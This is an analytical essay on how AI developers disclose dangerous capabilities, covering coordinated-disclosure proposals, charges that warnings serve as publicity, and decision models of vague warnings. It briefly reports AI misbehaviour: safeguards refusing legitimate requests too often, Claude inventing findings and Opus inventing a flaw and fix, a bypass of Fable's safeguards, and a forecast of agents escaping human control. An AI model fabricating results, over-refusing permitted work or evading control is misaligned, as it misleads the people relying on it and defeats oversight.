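In coordinated vulnerability disclosure, an established practice in the software industry, whoever finds a flaw tells the maker privately, and the public hears about it once a fix is ready. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024), which draws on interviews with 66 experts, proposes extending this practice to dangerous abilities of AI models. "Dual-use" means that people can use an ability for harm or for good, as with finding flaws in software.

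Under the proposal, a finder, such as the developer or an outside tester, would report the ability to a coordinator, preferably within the US government. The coordinator would sort the reports and pass the important ones to defenders, the agencies and companies that can reduce the harm. For example, a government could ask DNA makers to check orders more carefully, a developer could restrict access to the model, and a cloud company could refuse to run it. Like Anthropic's critics, the proposal holds that reporting has to lead to action when action is necessary.

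Defenders would get the most time if attackers either didn't know about the ability or couldn't get a model that had it. A public warning alerts attackers to the ability, so a developer that issues one is relying on its control over the model and on nobody else building a similar one soon.

Private reports can also be noise. Many interviewees thought current definitions of dangerous capabilities were too vague, and the proposal warns that companies afraid of liability might report everything and flood the coordinator. Officials also need specifics. Representative Ted Lieu, quoted in the proposal, told Politico that fear of advanced models wasn't enough to legislate on and that he "would need to know what is the threat or the harm."

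The proposal uses a hypothetical case to show how the system should work. A developer discovers during training that its model can attack critical infrastructure by itself, and tells the coordinator, which tells CISA. CISA confirms the finding, and agencies use the model to find and fix flaws across several industries. A year later, an adversary attacks with a similar model and achieves very little.

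The US government was not well set up to do this in late 2026. *As the White House touts its AI task force* (Geller, 2026) reported in November that the task force didn't include CISA, the agency at the center of the imaginary case. Experts said this omission could make it harder for the task force to work with infrastructure operators. The idea of a central hub still has supporters, and *Before the Next Mythos Moment* (Hersman, 2026) argued for an "AI threat fusion center."

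AI companies do have a working channel among themselves. In March 2025 the members of the Frontier Model Forum (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) agreed to share information about flaws in their models, threats to them and dangerous capabilities. According to the forum's *Progress Update* from February 2026, they have shared information about security vulnerabilities and collections of jailbreaks, which are ways around a model's safeguards. Such sharing could be very useful against a group like GTG-1002, because after Anthropic bans the attackers they may try another company's model, and that company would know what to look for.

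Like the critics, the Frontier Model Forum objects to vague information. Its *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (May 2026) warns against "low-value noise," meaning information without context, priority or clear relevance to the recipient's decisions. It credits the Forum's information-sharing agreement with concrete safety improvements at member companies, but gives no example of an attack that sharing stopped.

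### Who misses out

Hospitals and water utilities are not part of the Forum's agreement, though they may need help most. Meserole (2026), the Forum's director, told a US House subcommittee in *Testimony of Chris Meserole* that advanced AI was a particular danger to small, under-resourced operators in water, energy, healthcare and local government. Forum members may use what they learn under the agreement only for listed purposes, which include improving threat detection but not warning outside organizations. A member such as Microsoft might therefore be able to protect its customers without telling them anything.

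Private disclosure can indirectly protect people who never receive it, which is the best answer to the charge that it helps only insiders. If Anthropic gives a security company the hash of a malicious file, the company can add it to its product, and a small clinic that uses the product is safer even if nobody there has read about the threat. But this works only for clinics that have such a product and keep it updated. It also doesn't fix mistakes that only the clinic can correct, such as leaving an old server connected to the internet.

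Other AI developers are missing as well, including DeepSeek, which is not a member of the Forum. In February the Forum planned to try sharing with nonmembers, starting with other leading AI companies, but in May it still described this as future work. Even if every developer were included, attackers could run openly released models on their own computers, where no developer can see what they are doing or ban them.

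Governments outside the United States would depend on American decisions about what to pass on. The 2024 proposal suggests telling allies such as the other Five Eyes countries, but it does not cover reporting systems in other countries. GTG-1002's targets were in several countries, and the September 2026 report describes attacks on government bodies in North Africa and Southeast Asia, regions with no Five Eyes members.

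Meserole recommended building on existing channels, including the information-sharing centers that many industries run, because new institutions take time to earn trust. These channels would reach many more defenders than the Forum does. But the legal basis for sharing information in the US has become less secure. In November 2026, as the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 neared expiry, a federal task force discussed how to encourage banks, energy companies and emergency services to report AI-powered attacks, according to EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026).

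Independent researchers miss out too, since giving indicators to business partners doesn't let anyone else check Anthropic's claims.

An organization also can't ask for a private warning that it doesn't know exists. Anthropic's public report revealed that GTG-1002 was active, but it didn't name the partners who had the indicators. A chemical manufacturer could learn from the report that the group had attacked companies like itself, but not whom to call to find out whether it had been attacked too.

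## The case that warnings promote the companies that issue them

People who can't see the private details behind a warning have to rely on the developer's account of the danger, and the developer has a stake in what they believe. A company that warns that its model can break into well-defended networks is also telling customers and investors that the model is very capable. The same warning may persuade legislators to pass rules that rivals would find harder to follow, and it costs almost nothing to publish. Some critics conclude that these warnings are mainly publicity.

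### GPT-2

The accusation is older than ChatGPT. In February 2019 OpenAI, then a nonprofit, announced GPT-2, a model that could write several paragraphs of fairly coherent text. Citing "concerns about malicious applications", OpenAI released only a much smaller version. *Better language models and their implications* (2019) listed possible misuses such as fake news articles, impersonation and phishing. The post also announced "state-of-the-art performance on many language modeling benchmarks" and mentioned that OpenAI was hiring.

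*Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (Howard, 2019) reported the next day that academics who worked on language software were mostly hostile and claimed, among other things, that OpenAI was withholding the model only to attract media attention. KDnuggets' *OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019) explained the theory that journalists write more about research they can present as dangerous, so withholding the model would make OpenAI better known and its safety work look more valuable.

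The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) objected that OpenAI had let a few journalists use the full model while refusing access to academics. OpenAI had published only a list of general risks, without a rigorous assessment. It had called its decision an experiment in "responsible disclosure," another name for the coordinated disclosure of software flaws. EFF pointed out that no company could issue a fix for convincing fake text, and that OpenAI had set no date for releasing the rest.

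OpenAI released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November. *How to Share Dangerous AI* reports that OpenAI had found no malicious use of the earlier versions and knew of five other groups that had reproduced the full model. So GPT-2 was probably less dangerous than the coverage implied. But the way people used the smaller versions couldn't show what they would have done with the largest one, and OpenAI had admitted from the start that it wasn't sure its decision was right. According to a review of the year by CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, policy specialists mostly welcomed the attempt to set norms for publishing risky research.

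### The charge of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture happens when an industry gets its regulators to serve its interests instead of the public's. In November 2025, after Anthropic's GTG-1002 report led US Senator Chris Murphy to call for tougher AI regulation, Yann LeCun told Murphy he was being "played by people who want regulatory capture," according to The Stack. LeCun also accused Anthropic of wanting open-source models "regulated out of existence."

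If legislators required developers to cut off anyone who misused a model, Anthropic and OpenAI could comply by closing that person's account, but the developer of an openly released model couldn't. A frightening report about misuse could therefore lead to rules that hurt open developers most, even if nobody intended that.

LeCun had an interest too, since he worked for Meta, which relied on open models. He had made a similar charge against other companies, as reported in The Decoder's *Meta's AI chief says OpenAI's and Google Deepmind's AI optimism is overblown*. But in June 2026, after leaving Meta, he attacked the US government for blocking foreigners' access to Anthropic's models, according to TechCentral.ie's *LeCun blasts Fable and Mythos bans* (2026). He seems to dislike AI restrictions regardless of who benefits.

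David Sacks, an AI adviser to President Trump, also accused Anthropic of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering," according to The Decoder's *LeCun accuses Anthropic of exploiting AI cyberattack fears for regulatory capture*. Anthropic replied that it had supported SB 53, a California AI safety bill, only after legislators exempted all but the biggest labs, as 404 Media's *Anthropic promises Trump admin its AI is not woke* reported. This is good evidence that Anthropic wasn't trying to burden start-ups with paperwork. It doesn't fully answer LeCun, because a developer large enough to be covered by the bill can also be open.

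The dispute over open models returned in July 2026, when Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) reported that Google and OpenAI had signed a letter supporting them and Anthropic had not. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, answered that the company had never called for banning open models and that less capable ones were "a public good." He still wanted tighter controls on what could make powerful models dangerous, including sales of advanced chips to authoritarian governments. So Anthropic was not asking for the ban LeCun had described, but controls on the most powerful models could still limit what open developers release.

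### The publicity around Mythos

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, it said the model was too good at finding and exploiting security flaws for a general release, and it gave access to about 40 organizations. The psychologist Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of the AI industry, at first credited the company with "admirable restraint" in *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?* He also passed on a friend's view that outsiders cannot tell real concern from marketing, and that governments should therefore oversee releases.

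Marcus soon became more critical. In *Three reasons to think that the Claude Mythos announcement from Anthropic was overblown*, he wrote that open models could already do a fair amount of what Mythos did, at least in a simplified test, and that Mythos was only incrementally better than other recent models. In June, Anthropic released Fable 5, which uses the same underlying model as Mythos 5 with added safeguards. Marcus responded in *The revenge of Claude Mythos* that the company was following a routine of "scare, hype, release." He noted that Anthropic's valuation had jumped after the Mythos announcement, and that Amodei and others now at Anthropic had co-written the GPT-2 post.

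The release of Fable 5 is weaker evidence than Marcus suggested. Anthropic had designed the added safeguards to block the hacking abilities it had warned about, and it still restricted access to Mythos 5. The rise in valuation doesn't prove much either, since investors would probably pay more for a company with a better model even if the company said nothing alarming. A simplified test may leave out the hardest part of the work, which is finding the flaw in a large program.

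Marcus had a stronger case for doubting that Mythos was far ahead of its rivals. By May, security tests suggested that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was nearly as good as Mythos at finding and exploiting flaws, according to Axios' *OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders* (2026). But those tests also supported Anthropic's claim that AI models had become good at hacking.

OpenAI initially set itself apart from Anthropic by promising to make its cyber tools "as widely available as possible while preventing misuse," as quoted in Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026). But in May it limited GPT-5.5-Cyber, a version with fewer guardrails, to vetted defenders of critical infrastructure. A rival might copy a restriction because it shares the worry or because it has seen the attention the restriction attracts, so OpenAI's decision doesn't settle whether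 warnings serve as promotion.

### Reassurance before the share offerings

Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, reported that Anthropic had confidentially filed for a stock-market listing in June 2026, and that a recent funding round had valued it at $965 billion. If alarming warnings help sell shares, a company's warnings should become more alarming as its offering approaches.

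In September, Anthropic did nearly the opposite. It was closer to a public offering than the other company, and Axios reported that it could publish its prospectus within a week. Yet its announcement of new Fable and Mythos versions was mostly about convenience. Customers had complained that the earlier versions refused too many legitimate requests. Anthropic said that safeguards would interrupt medical and biology questions 85% less often, and that some users would see roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interruptions per session.

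OpenAI, which was at an earlier stage, sounded more worried. It warned that Astra's safeguards might mistakenly block legitimate work. Its head of strategic futures, Dean Ball, published an essay predicting that future AI agents would escape human control and "pay their own bills for the compute they run on."

This was only one week of announcements, but it suggests that an offering gives a company reasons both to emphasize risk and to play it down. Investors want a powerful product, but also one that customers can use and governments won't ban.

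### Why a biased speaker has to be vague

Economists call a statement cheap talk if the speaker gives up nothing by making it and the listener can't verify it. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, modeled a well-informed sender who talks to a receiver whose decision affects them both. In their model, a sender whose interests differ from the receiver's reveals only a range in which the truth lies, and the range gets wider the more their interests differ.

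A small example shows why. It takes its numbers from *Lecture 4* of an MIT course on game theory (Wolitzky, 2024) and applies them to a warning about AI. Suppose that a model's danger ranges from 0 (harmless) to 1 (catastrophic), and that recipients initially consider every value equally likely. Only the developer knows the true value. Recipients want their level of precaution to match the danger, but the developer wants it to be 0.1 higher, because a little extra alarm advertises the model. Each side's loss is the square of the difference between the actual level of precaution and the level it wanted.

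Recipients can't trust exact numbers, because if they did trust them, a developer that knew the danger was 0.4 would announce 0.5. Once recipients learned to subtract 0.1, the developer would add more, and the numbers would soon mean nothing.

Two rough messages, "low" and "high," can still work. Call the boundary between them *c*. Recipients who hear "low" know only that the danger is somewhere between 0 and *c*, so they react at the midpoint, *c*/2. Those who hear "high" react at (1 + *c*)/2. For both messages to be honest, a developer whose model is exactly at the boundary must have no preference between them. That developer wants a reaction of *c* + 0.1, which must therefore be halfway between the two reactions on offer:

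*c* + 0.1 = (1 + 2*c*)/4

The solution is *c* = 0.3. Recipients react to "low" with 0.15 and to "high" with 0.65. A developer that knows the danger is 0.2 wants a reaction of 0.3, but 0.15 is closer to 0.3 than 0.65 is, so it honestly says "low."

The same method gives the results for other sizes of bias:

| Extra alarm the developer wants | Most messages recipients can believe | Ranges |
|---|---|---|
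| 0.05 | 3 | 0 to 0.13; 0.13 to 0.47; 0.47 to 1 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0 to 0.3; 0.3 to 1 |
| 0.2 | 2 | 0 to 0.1; 0.1 to 1 |
| 0.25 or more | 1 | 0 to 1, which tells recipients nothing |

In each case, the most alarming message covers the widest range of risk levels. A developer with a bias toward alarm can be fairly precise when it says that a model is safe, but has to be vague when it says that one is dangerous. If a developer wanted as much alarm as possible regardless of the truth, recipients would have to ignore its messages completely.

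So a warning can be vague even when the developer has no secret to protect. OpenAI's December 2025 forecast had no probability or date. A conflict of interest or honest uncertainty could explain that omission, but fear of helping attackers does not.

A warning's credibility also depends on who hears it. Wolitzky notes that a sender may be more believable in public if it wants to move two listeners in opposite directions. For example, an AI company may want customers to think its model is powerful and regulators to think it is safe. If both hear the same statement, exaggerating the model's power to impress customers will frighten regulators. In private, the company could tell each group something different. But a private warning can be more honest if the company and the listener want the same thing, as a developer and a software maker may when they both want a flaw fixed.

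### Warnings that cost something

A company can make a warning more believable by doing something that would not be worth the expense if the warning were false. Economists call this a costly signal. In the simplest version, the sender visibly throws money away. *On Cheap Talk and Burned Money* (Kartik 2005) built on earlier work showing that this can let a biased sender communicate more information. But a company that is bluffing can also afford the expense if publicity or new business repays it.

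OpenAI lost some goodwill among researchers by withholding GPT-2, but probably little money, since it had published the work as research and wasn't selling the model. Withholding Mythos looks much more expensive. The podcaster Rob Wiblin argued that Mythos could have pushed Anthropic's annual revenue into the hundreds of billions of dollars, which would make the decision a strong signal. *Against credulous AI hype* quotes this argument and objects that Wiblin gave no source for the figure and didn't consider that the model might not have been ready to sell. Anthropic also released Fable 5 about two months later, so it mostly delayed its revenue instead of giving it up.

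Restricting access has an obvious commercial benefit, since it can create demand that few advertising campaigns match. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that organizations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview, and that the company had admitted more than 200 companies and governments by early June. Fable 5's safeguards are better evidence of sincerity, because they annoyed paying customers. Anthropic's Dianne Penn told Axios that the company was being deliberately conservative and that the safeguards might turn away some legitimate security work. Anthropic loosened them in September.

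A company can also pay to change its own systems, as OpenAI and Anthropic did when they moved to new encryption earlier than planned. Customers hardly notice this work, so it is poor advertising unless the company announces it. But if the company would have had to do the work eventually, its only extra expense is from doing it sooner.

### What a motive can't settle

A warning can be true even if the company issuing it benefits from it. OpenAI listed phishing among the misuses of language models in 2019, and Anthropic's study of banned accounts later recorded attackers using them for it. The GTG-1002 report would also have been odd as pure advertising, because Anthropic admitted in it that spies had misused its product and that Claude had made up some of its findings.

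Alarming warnings can also hurt the company that issues them. On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic employees, so the company disabled both models for everyone. Peter Girnus, a cybersecurity researcher quoted by Kahn, blamed Anthropic's habit of describing its models as dangerous: "They wrote the legal predicate themselves and called it a brand."

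Other explanations are at least as plausible. Officials told Anthropic that they had acted after learning of a way around Fable's safeguards, and some observers saw the order as punishment for the company's earlier dispute with the Pentagon over military uses of its models. Anthropic replied that the technique was narrow and that similar abilities could be drawn from rival models such as GPT-5.5. The government lifted the controls after Anthropic agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*, and Fortune (2026) reported on July 1 that access was back. The episode shows that a reputation for dangerous products can hurt the seller, but it is weaker evidence about whether the April warning was sincere, because Anthropic may not have expected a ban at the time.

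Some people also blame the warnings for the public's dislike of AI, which would be another way they harm the industry. Amodei disagreed in August, in remarks quoted by Willison (2026). He thought the main cause was a distrust of companies and governments that goes back decades. If he is right, warnings harm AI companies less than the warnings' defenders suppose, and issuing them is weaker evidence that a company is sincere.

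Readers can judge a company's claim better by checking it than by guessing at the company's motives. In 2024 Jason Clinton, then Anthropic's security chief, wrote that the company's Opus model could identify complex security flaws with very simple instructions. The Stack recounts that the researcher Sean Heelan examined Clinton's post and found that Opus had apparently invented both the flaw and the fix. Clinton backed down. Heelan could catch the mistake because Clinton had published the example. When a warning gives no details, researchers have nothing comparable to check, so readers have to judge it largely by the company's interests and record.

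## When a warning without details can change a decision

Someone who has decided how far to trust a developer still has to decide whether to act on its warning. Meteorologists have studied such decisions since the early twentieth century, because people who use forecasts also have to pay for precautions before they know whether they will need them.

### The cost-loss model

Richardson explains the standard model in *Predictability and economic value*. A road authority can grit a road tonight at a cost *C*. If it does nothing and ice forms, it loses *L*. When the probability of ice is *p*, doing nothing costs *pL* on average, so gritting pays if *p* is greater than *C*/*L*.

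Richardson assumes that the precaution prevents the whole loss. Security measures rarely do, so let *e* be the share of the loss that a measure prevents. A recipient who acts pays *C* and still expects to lose (1 − *e*)*pL*. Acting beats doing nothing when

*C* + (1 − *e*)*pL* < *pL*

which simplifies to

*p* > *C*/(*eL*)

The right-hand side is the recipient's threshold for acting. It is low when a precaution is easy and guards against a huge loss, and high when the precaution is burdensome and often fails.

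Thresholds in weather decisions seem to be low. Richardson lists estimates of *C*/*L* including 0.03 for drying raisins, 0.02 to 0.05 for orchards (from the meteorologist Allan Murphy's 1977 work) and 0.125 for winter road gritting. A grower with a ratio of 0.03 should protect the crop whenever the chance of damage exceeds 3%.

The model assumes that money can measure everything at stake and that the recipient cares only about the long-run average. A hospital that one bad attack could ruin should use a larger figure for *L*, which lowers its threshold.

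### What a warning does to the probability

Suppose a hospital thinks there is a 5% chance of a certain kind of attack in the coming year. The attack would cost $1 million. Replacing the vulnerable system would cost $100,000 and stop the attack completely, so replacement is worthwhile only if the chance of an attack is above 10%. At 5%, the hospital does better to keep the system and accept an average loss of $50,000.

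A hypothetical developer issues a warning in 80% of the cases where the threat is real and in 30% of those where it isn't (its false alarm rate). In 1,000 cases like this one, the threat is real in 50, and the developer warns in 40 of them. It also issues 285 false alarms in the other 950. So 40 of its 325 warnings are right, which gives a posterior probability (the probability that the threat is real after hearing the warning) of 12.3%.

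That is above 10%, so the hospital should replace the system whenever it hears a warning. Over the 1,000 cases, it pays 10 for each of the 325 warnings and loses 100 in each of the 10 cases the developer missed. Its average cost falls from 5 to 4.25, so the warnings are worth 0.75, or $7,500, per case. A perfect source would be worth 4.5 per case, because the hospital would pay for a replacement only in the 50 cases that needed one. The engineer Ronald Howard formalized this way of valuing information in 1966.

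About seven in eight of these warnings are false, and the hospital is still right to act on every one.

If the false alarm rate is 60%, the developer issues 570 false alarms along with the same 40 correct warnings. Each warning still contains some information, since it raises the probability from 5% to 6.6%. But 6.6% is below the threshold, so the hospital does nothing and the warnings are worth nothing to it.

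The two rates affect the posterior only through their ratio. The odds of a real threat start at 1 to 19, and a warning multiplies them by 0.8/0.3, or about 2.7. Reaching the 10% threshold, which is odds of 1 to 9, takes a multiplier of at least 2.1. If a developer catches 80% of real threats, this hospital should therefore act on its warnings as long as its false alarm rate is no higher than about 38%.

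Very broad warnings do badly by this measure. If a developer would announce that attacks are about to get worse whether or not they were, the two rates are equal and the announcement does not change the probability. OpenAI says it plans as though each new model could reach the High threshold. That statement has the same weakness if someone reads it as news about a particular model, because OpenAI would also make this assumption about a model that did not reach the threshold.

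Repeated warnings add less evidence than they seem to. If a second developer with the same 80% and 30% rates reaches the same conclusion from separate evidence, the probability rises from 12.3% to 27%, but it stays at 12.3% if the second developer is only repeating the first. To the extent that the 150 organizations behind the August 2026 open letter relied on the same evidence, their signatures should raise the probability much less than 150 separate assessments would.

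### Who can use the same warning

The hospital may also have a generic option, such as limiting who can access its critical systems. Suppose this costs 2 and prevents 30% of the loss. The threshold is then 2/(0.3 × 100), or 6.7%, so a warning that raises the probability to 12.3% justifies the action. On average, the warnings are worth 0.55 to a hospital that has only this option. With the 60% false alarm rate, a warning raises the probability to only 6.6%, just below the threshold, so the warnings are again worth nothing.

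A warning that raises the probability from 5% to 12.3% changes the behavior of recipients whose thresholds lie between those numbers. Someone with a threshold of 20% still has no reason to act, and someone with a threshold of 4% should have acted already, so the warning is noise to both. Supporters and skeptics of nonspecific warnings may sometimes disagree because they have different recipients in mind.

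Richardson found the same pattern in real forecasts, made five days ahead, of whether more than a millimeter of rain would fall in a day. Users with a *C*/*L* of about 0.3 got up to 40% of the benefit that perfect forecasts would have given them, while those below 0.2 or above 0.6 got none.

People in the same organization can also start with different estimates of the risk. A hospital's security chief may already put it at 15% and want to replace the system, while the board puts it at 5% and won't pay. The warning doesn't change the chief's decision, but it can raise the board's estimate above 10%. This may be how Anthropic's announcement of Mythos freed up money for security.

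A developer can make a warning more valuable, without revealing anything about the attack, by saying how worried it is. Suppose it labels each warning "serious" or "slight." It issues serious warnings in 50% of real cases and 5% of false ones, and slight warnings in 30% of real cases and 25% of false ones, so the totals are still 80% and 30%. But the probability that the case is real is now 34% after a serious warning and 5.9% after a slight one. The hospital can replace its system only after serious warnings, which raises the value of the warnings to it from 0.75 to 1.78. Richardson also found that forecasts stated as probabilities helped a much wider range of users than yes-or-no forecasts, because each user could apply their own threshold.

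Leaving out *which* system is at risk has a different effect. Suppose the hospital has four systems, all equally likely to be the target, and replacing any one costs 10. If the warning names none of them, each has a 3.1% probability of being the target, so the hospital shouldn't replace any. It can still take the generic action, which covers all four and is worth 0.55. If the warning named the system, the hospital would replace it and gain 0.75. The name is therefore worth 0.20 to a hospital that can take either action.

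Even learning the name of the vulnerable system may not help a hospital that has already taken the generic action. The hospital would now lose 70 in an attack instead of 100, so replacing the named system is justified only if the probability of an attack is above 10/70, or 14.3%. The warning doesn't raise the probability that high. A well-prepared organization therefore needs a more reliable warning than a badly prepared one before it spends more.

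### What silence tells a recipient

The developer stays silent in 675 of the 1,000 cases, and the threat is real in 10 of those. Silence therefore lowers the probability that the threat is real from 5% to 1.5%.

That doesn't help a hospital with a threshold of 10%, which would have done nothing anyway, but it does help one with a low threshold. If replacing the system costs only 4, the hospital should replace it even without a warning. If a developer gives warnings, the hospital can instead wait for one and accept the risk of a missed attack, at an average cost of 2.3. The saving of 1.7 is more than twice what the warnings were worth to the first hospital, and all of it comes from the times when the developer gives no warning.

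Recipients can rely on a developer's silence only if they know it would have warned them of a real threat. Suppose the developer gives half of its warnings, true and false alike, to the government instead of the public. A public warning still means a 12.3% chance of a real threat, because true and false public warnings have both become half as likely. But public silence now leaves a 3.6% chance of a real threat, and the saving falls from 1.7 to 0.35. Private warnings can therefore make public silence less reassuring, even when they are the best way to fix the problem.

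If a developer reports only when it chooses to, readers can't tell whether silence means it found no danger or is withholding what it found. It could reduce this problem by reporting on a schedule and stating for every new model whether the model reached a capability threshold. Readers could then treat a "no" as good news.

### Steps that are already planned

Because most of what the Five Eyes agencies and the open letter recommended was standing advice, many recipients were going to follow it eventually. For them, the only benefit of a warning is that they act sooner.

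Suppose the hospital plans to replace its system in six months, and the attack, if it comes, is equally likely at any time during the year. Doing the work now prevents half of the expected harm. The hospital was going to pay for the new system anyway, so the only extra cost comes from hurrying, such as overtime and delays to other projects. If that cost is 3, the threshold for hurrying is 3/(0.5 × 100), or 6%. The warnings are worth 1.03 with the lower false alarm rate and 0.17 with the higher one. If the replacement were only a month away, hurrying would prevent a twelfth of the harm and the threshold would be 36%.

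| What the hospital can do | Action threshold | Value with 30% false alarms | Value with 60% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace the system: costs 10, prevents all the harm | 10% | 0.75 | 0 |
| Take a generic action: costs 2, prevents 30% | 6.7% | 0.55 | 0 |
| Bring a planned replacement forward six months: costs 3, prevents half | 6% | 1.03 | 0.17 |
| Skip a cheap replacement when the developer is silent: costs 4, prevents all the harm | 4% | 1.70 | 0.56 |

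A date would be particularly useful to a hospital with a plan. If the developer expects no attack for eight months, the hospital can keep to its schedule.

Slow work has the opposite problem. If the replacement takes nine months, starting today protects the hospital only for the last three months of the year, and the threshold rises to 40%. The same work is much easier to justify over five years.

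A recipient can also wait for details. Suppose a full notice will arrive in a month and settle whether the threat is real. A hospital that waits runs a small risk of an attack during that month, which costs it 1.0 on average. It then pays for the replacement only if the notice confirms the threat, which adds 1.1 on average. The total of about 2.2 is far below the 10 it would spend by acting at once. A vague warning is therefore a weak reason to take an expensive step if better information will come soon, but a stronger one if the details will probably emerge only from the first attacks.

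### Blackwell's theorem

In every row of the table, the warnings are worth zero or more, and the more accurate developer's warnings are worth at least as much as the less accurate developer's. The statistician David Blackwell proved a general version of this.

The theorem depends on the idea of a garbling. One source of information is a garbling of another if someone could produce its messages by randomly altering the other's messages without knowing the truth. The warnings from the developer with the 60% false alarm rate are a garbling of those from the developer with the 30% rate. Someone who relayed a random 88% of the better developer's warnings, and added warnings in a random 48% of the cases where it gave none, would warn in 80% of cases where the risk is real and 60% of cases where it isn't.

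*The Theorems of Dr. David Blackwell and Their Contributions to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists three conditions that are equivalent:

- The second source is a garbling of the first.
- Any strategy that a recipient could carry out with the second source is also possible with the first.
- Every recipient who updates probabilities correctly and then chooses the best action does at least as well with the first source, whatever their starting beliefs, costs and losses.

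The first condition leads to the others because a recipient who has the better source can always garble it and carry on as if they had the worse one. More surprisingly, the reverse is also true. If every such recipient does at least as well with one source, garbling it can produce the other. Blackwell (1951), in *Comparison of Experiments*, proved this for situations with two possible states, such as "threat" and "no threat," and left the general case open. The statisticians Sherman and Stein then extended the proof to sources with a finite number of possible messages, and Blackwell (1953), in *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments*, removed that restriction.

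It follows that, for a lone decision-maker for whom reading takes no time or effort, less detail is never better, because deleting a system's name or merging "serious" with "slight" is a garbling. Information also never harms this decision-maker on average, because hearing nothing is a garbling of any source.

The theorem doesn't rank every pair of sources. A more reluctant developer than the one in the example might warn in 50% of real cases and 5% of false ones. Neither developer's warnings are a garbling of the other's. The reluctant developer's warnings are worth more to the hospital with the 10% threshold (1.78 against 0.75), while the first developer's are worth more to the hospital with the 4% threshold (1.70 against 1.21). So no single level of caution about issuing warnings suits everyone.

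The theorem also assumes that recipients respond correctly. Suppose the hospital with the 10% threshold instead replaces systems whenever the danger passes 6%. It will act on every warning from the developer with the 60% false alarm rate, and its average loss will be 7.1, compared with 5 without the warnings. *Blackwell-Monotone Updating Rules* (2023) reaches the same result for people who overreact to news. Even when choosing between only two actions, they can be worse off with some information than with none, because they abandon their original choice too readily.

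*Designing Experiments for External Decision Makers* (Iqbal and Rainforth, 2026) studies this problem from the information supplier's side. Other people act on the data by fixed rules that the supplier cannot change, as when a regulator applies a standard test to a drug trial or when anyone can use a public release. For rules based on the recipient's probabilities, the paper proves that more information is always safe only if the expected loss under the rule is a concave function of those probabilities, meaning that the curve never bends upward. The hospital's policy doesn't meet this condition, because its expected loss jumps from 6 to 10 as the probability of danger passes 6%. A developer that expects boards to overreact may therefore be right to hold back a weak warning, even if its only aim is to help them.

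### The cost of reading

In Blackwell's model, recipients spend no time reading. The economist Herbert Simon described the problem with this assumption in 1971: "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention" (quoted in Conversable Economist's *Economics of Information Overload*, 2015).

A hospital that replaces the system after a warning gains about $23,000 on average. If each warning takes $50 of staff time to read, the hospital could read about 460 warnings for every one that concerned it before the reading cost more than it saved. The $50 estimate is too low, however, if the person reading is also the only one who can install patches.

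The public has much less to gain. Herley (2009), in *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities*, considered an attack that hits 1% of users a year and takes 10 hours of each victim's time. That averages less than a second per user per day, so advice that takes each user longer than that wastes more time than the attack does, even if the advice works perfectly. Herley estimated that an hour a year of every US internet user's time was worth $2.6 billion, and argued that people who ignore most security advice act rationally. At the time, the US government's computer emergency team offered users 51 tips, each leading to at least a page of text.

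The effort of reading can therefore make a warning harmful overall, or make a shorter warning better than a longer one. *Optimal Attention Management* (Lipnowski, Mathevet and Wei, 2020) models a sender who wants the reader to make good decisions and a reader who finds learning effortful. Its example is a teacher whose student faces exam questions with the answers true, false or uncertain. When attention takes fairly little effort, the teacher does best to present some of the true or false answers as uncertain. When it takes more, the teacher should give only one side of some questions whose answer is uncertain. In both cases the student learns less than the teacher knows but does better on the exam, because the student attends more closely to what is left.

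This is a respectable argument for simplifying a warning, and even for exaggerating one, but it has limits. Lipnowski and colleagues found that full disclosure is always best when the only question is whether a threat is real, so the argument doesn't justify leaving out a developer's estimate of the probability. It may justify leaving out some details when readers also have to work out which system is in danger. The argument also assumes that the sender gives no weight to the reader's time. A sender who fully shared the reader's goals would have no reason to hold anything back, since readers in the model can ignore whatever they like.

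Readers often have to read a warning before they know they can ignore it. A developer can save them time by stating at the top whom the warning concerns and what to do, and putting the technical details further down, where specialists can still find them.

### When attackers read the warning too

In Blackwell's setting, the danger stays the same whatever the recipient learns. An attacker who reads the same notice can change it.

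In the earlier example of a hospital with four systems, learning which one is at risk after a warning improves the hospital's position by an average of 0.62, because it can replace that system instead of taking the generic action. A second hospital might be able to take the generic action but have no staff to replace anything. If naming the system at risk also helps attackers, the second hospital bears the risk. It still stands to lose 70 in an attack, so an increase of 0.9 percentage points in its chance of being attacked, from 12.3% to 13.2%, cancels out the first hospital's gain.

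The result depends heavily on how many recipients can act. If nine hospitals in ten could replace the system, publishing its name would be worthwhile unless doing so raised the risk to the tenth by about 8 percentage points. If only one in ten could replace it, an increase of 0.1 points for the other nine would be too much. This supports the coordinated disclosure rule of waiting for a fix, but most of the organizations at risk must also be able to install that fix.

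Even a vague warning can do more harm than good if it attracts attackers and gives defenders nothing to do. But attackers may give up on a technique if they learn from a warning that defenders are watching for it, although they may then target hospitals that are not watching.

If a developer can keep attackers out of the audience, Blackwell's first conclusion applies again. More detail is at least as good as less in a private warning, provided the recipients read it properly and don't leak it.

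### The missing numbers

Most of the model's inputs have no established values for AI developers' warnings, starting with the hit rate and the false alarm rate. A weather service can estimate these rates by comparing thousands of forecasts with what happened on those days. AI developers have issued far fewer warnings, and for many of them it is unclear what would count as being wrong. A warning that works may also look like a false alarm afterward, because the attack it described never succeeds.

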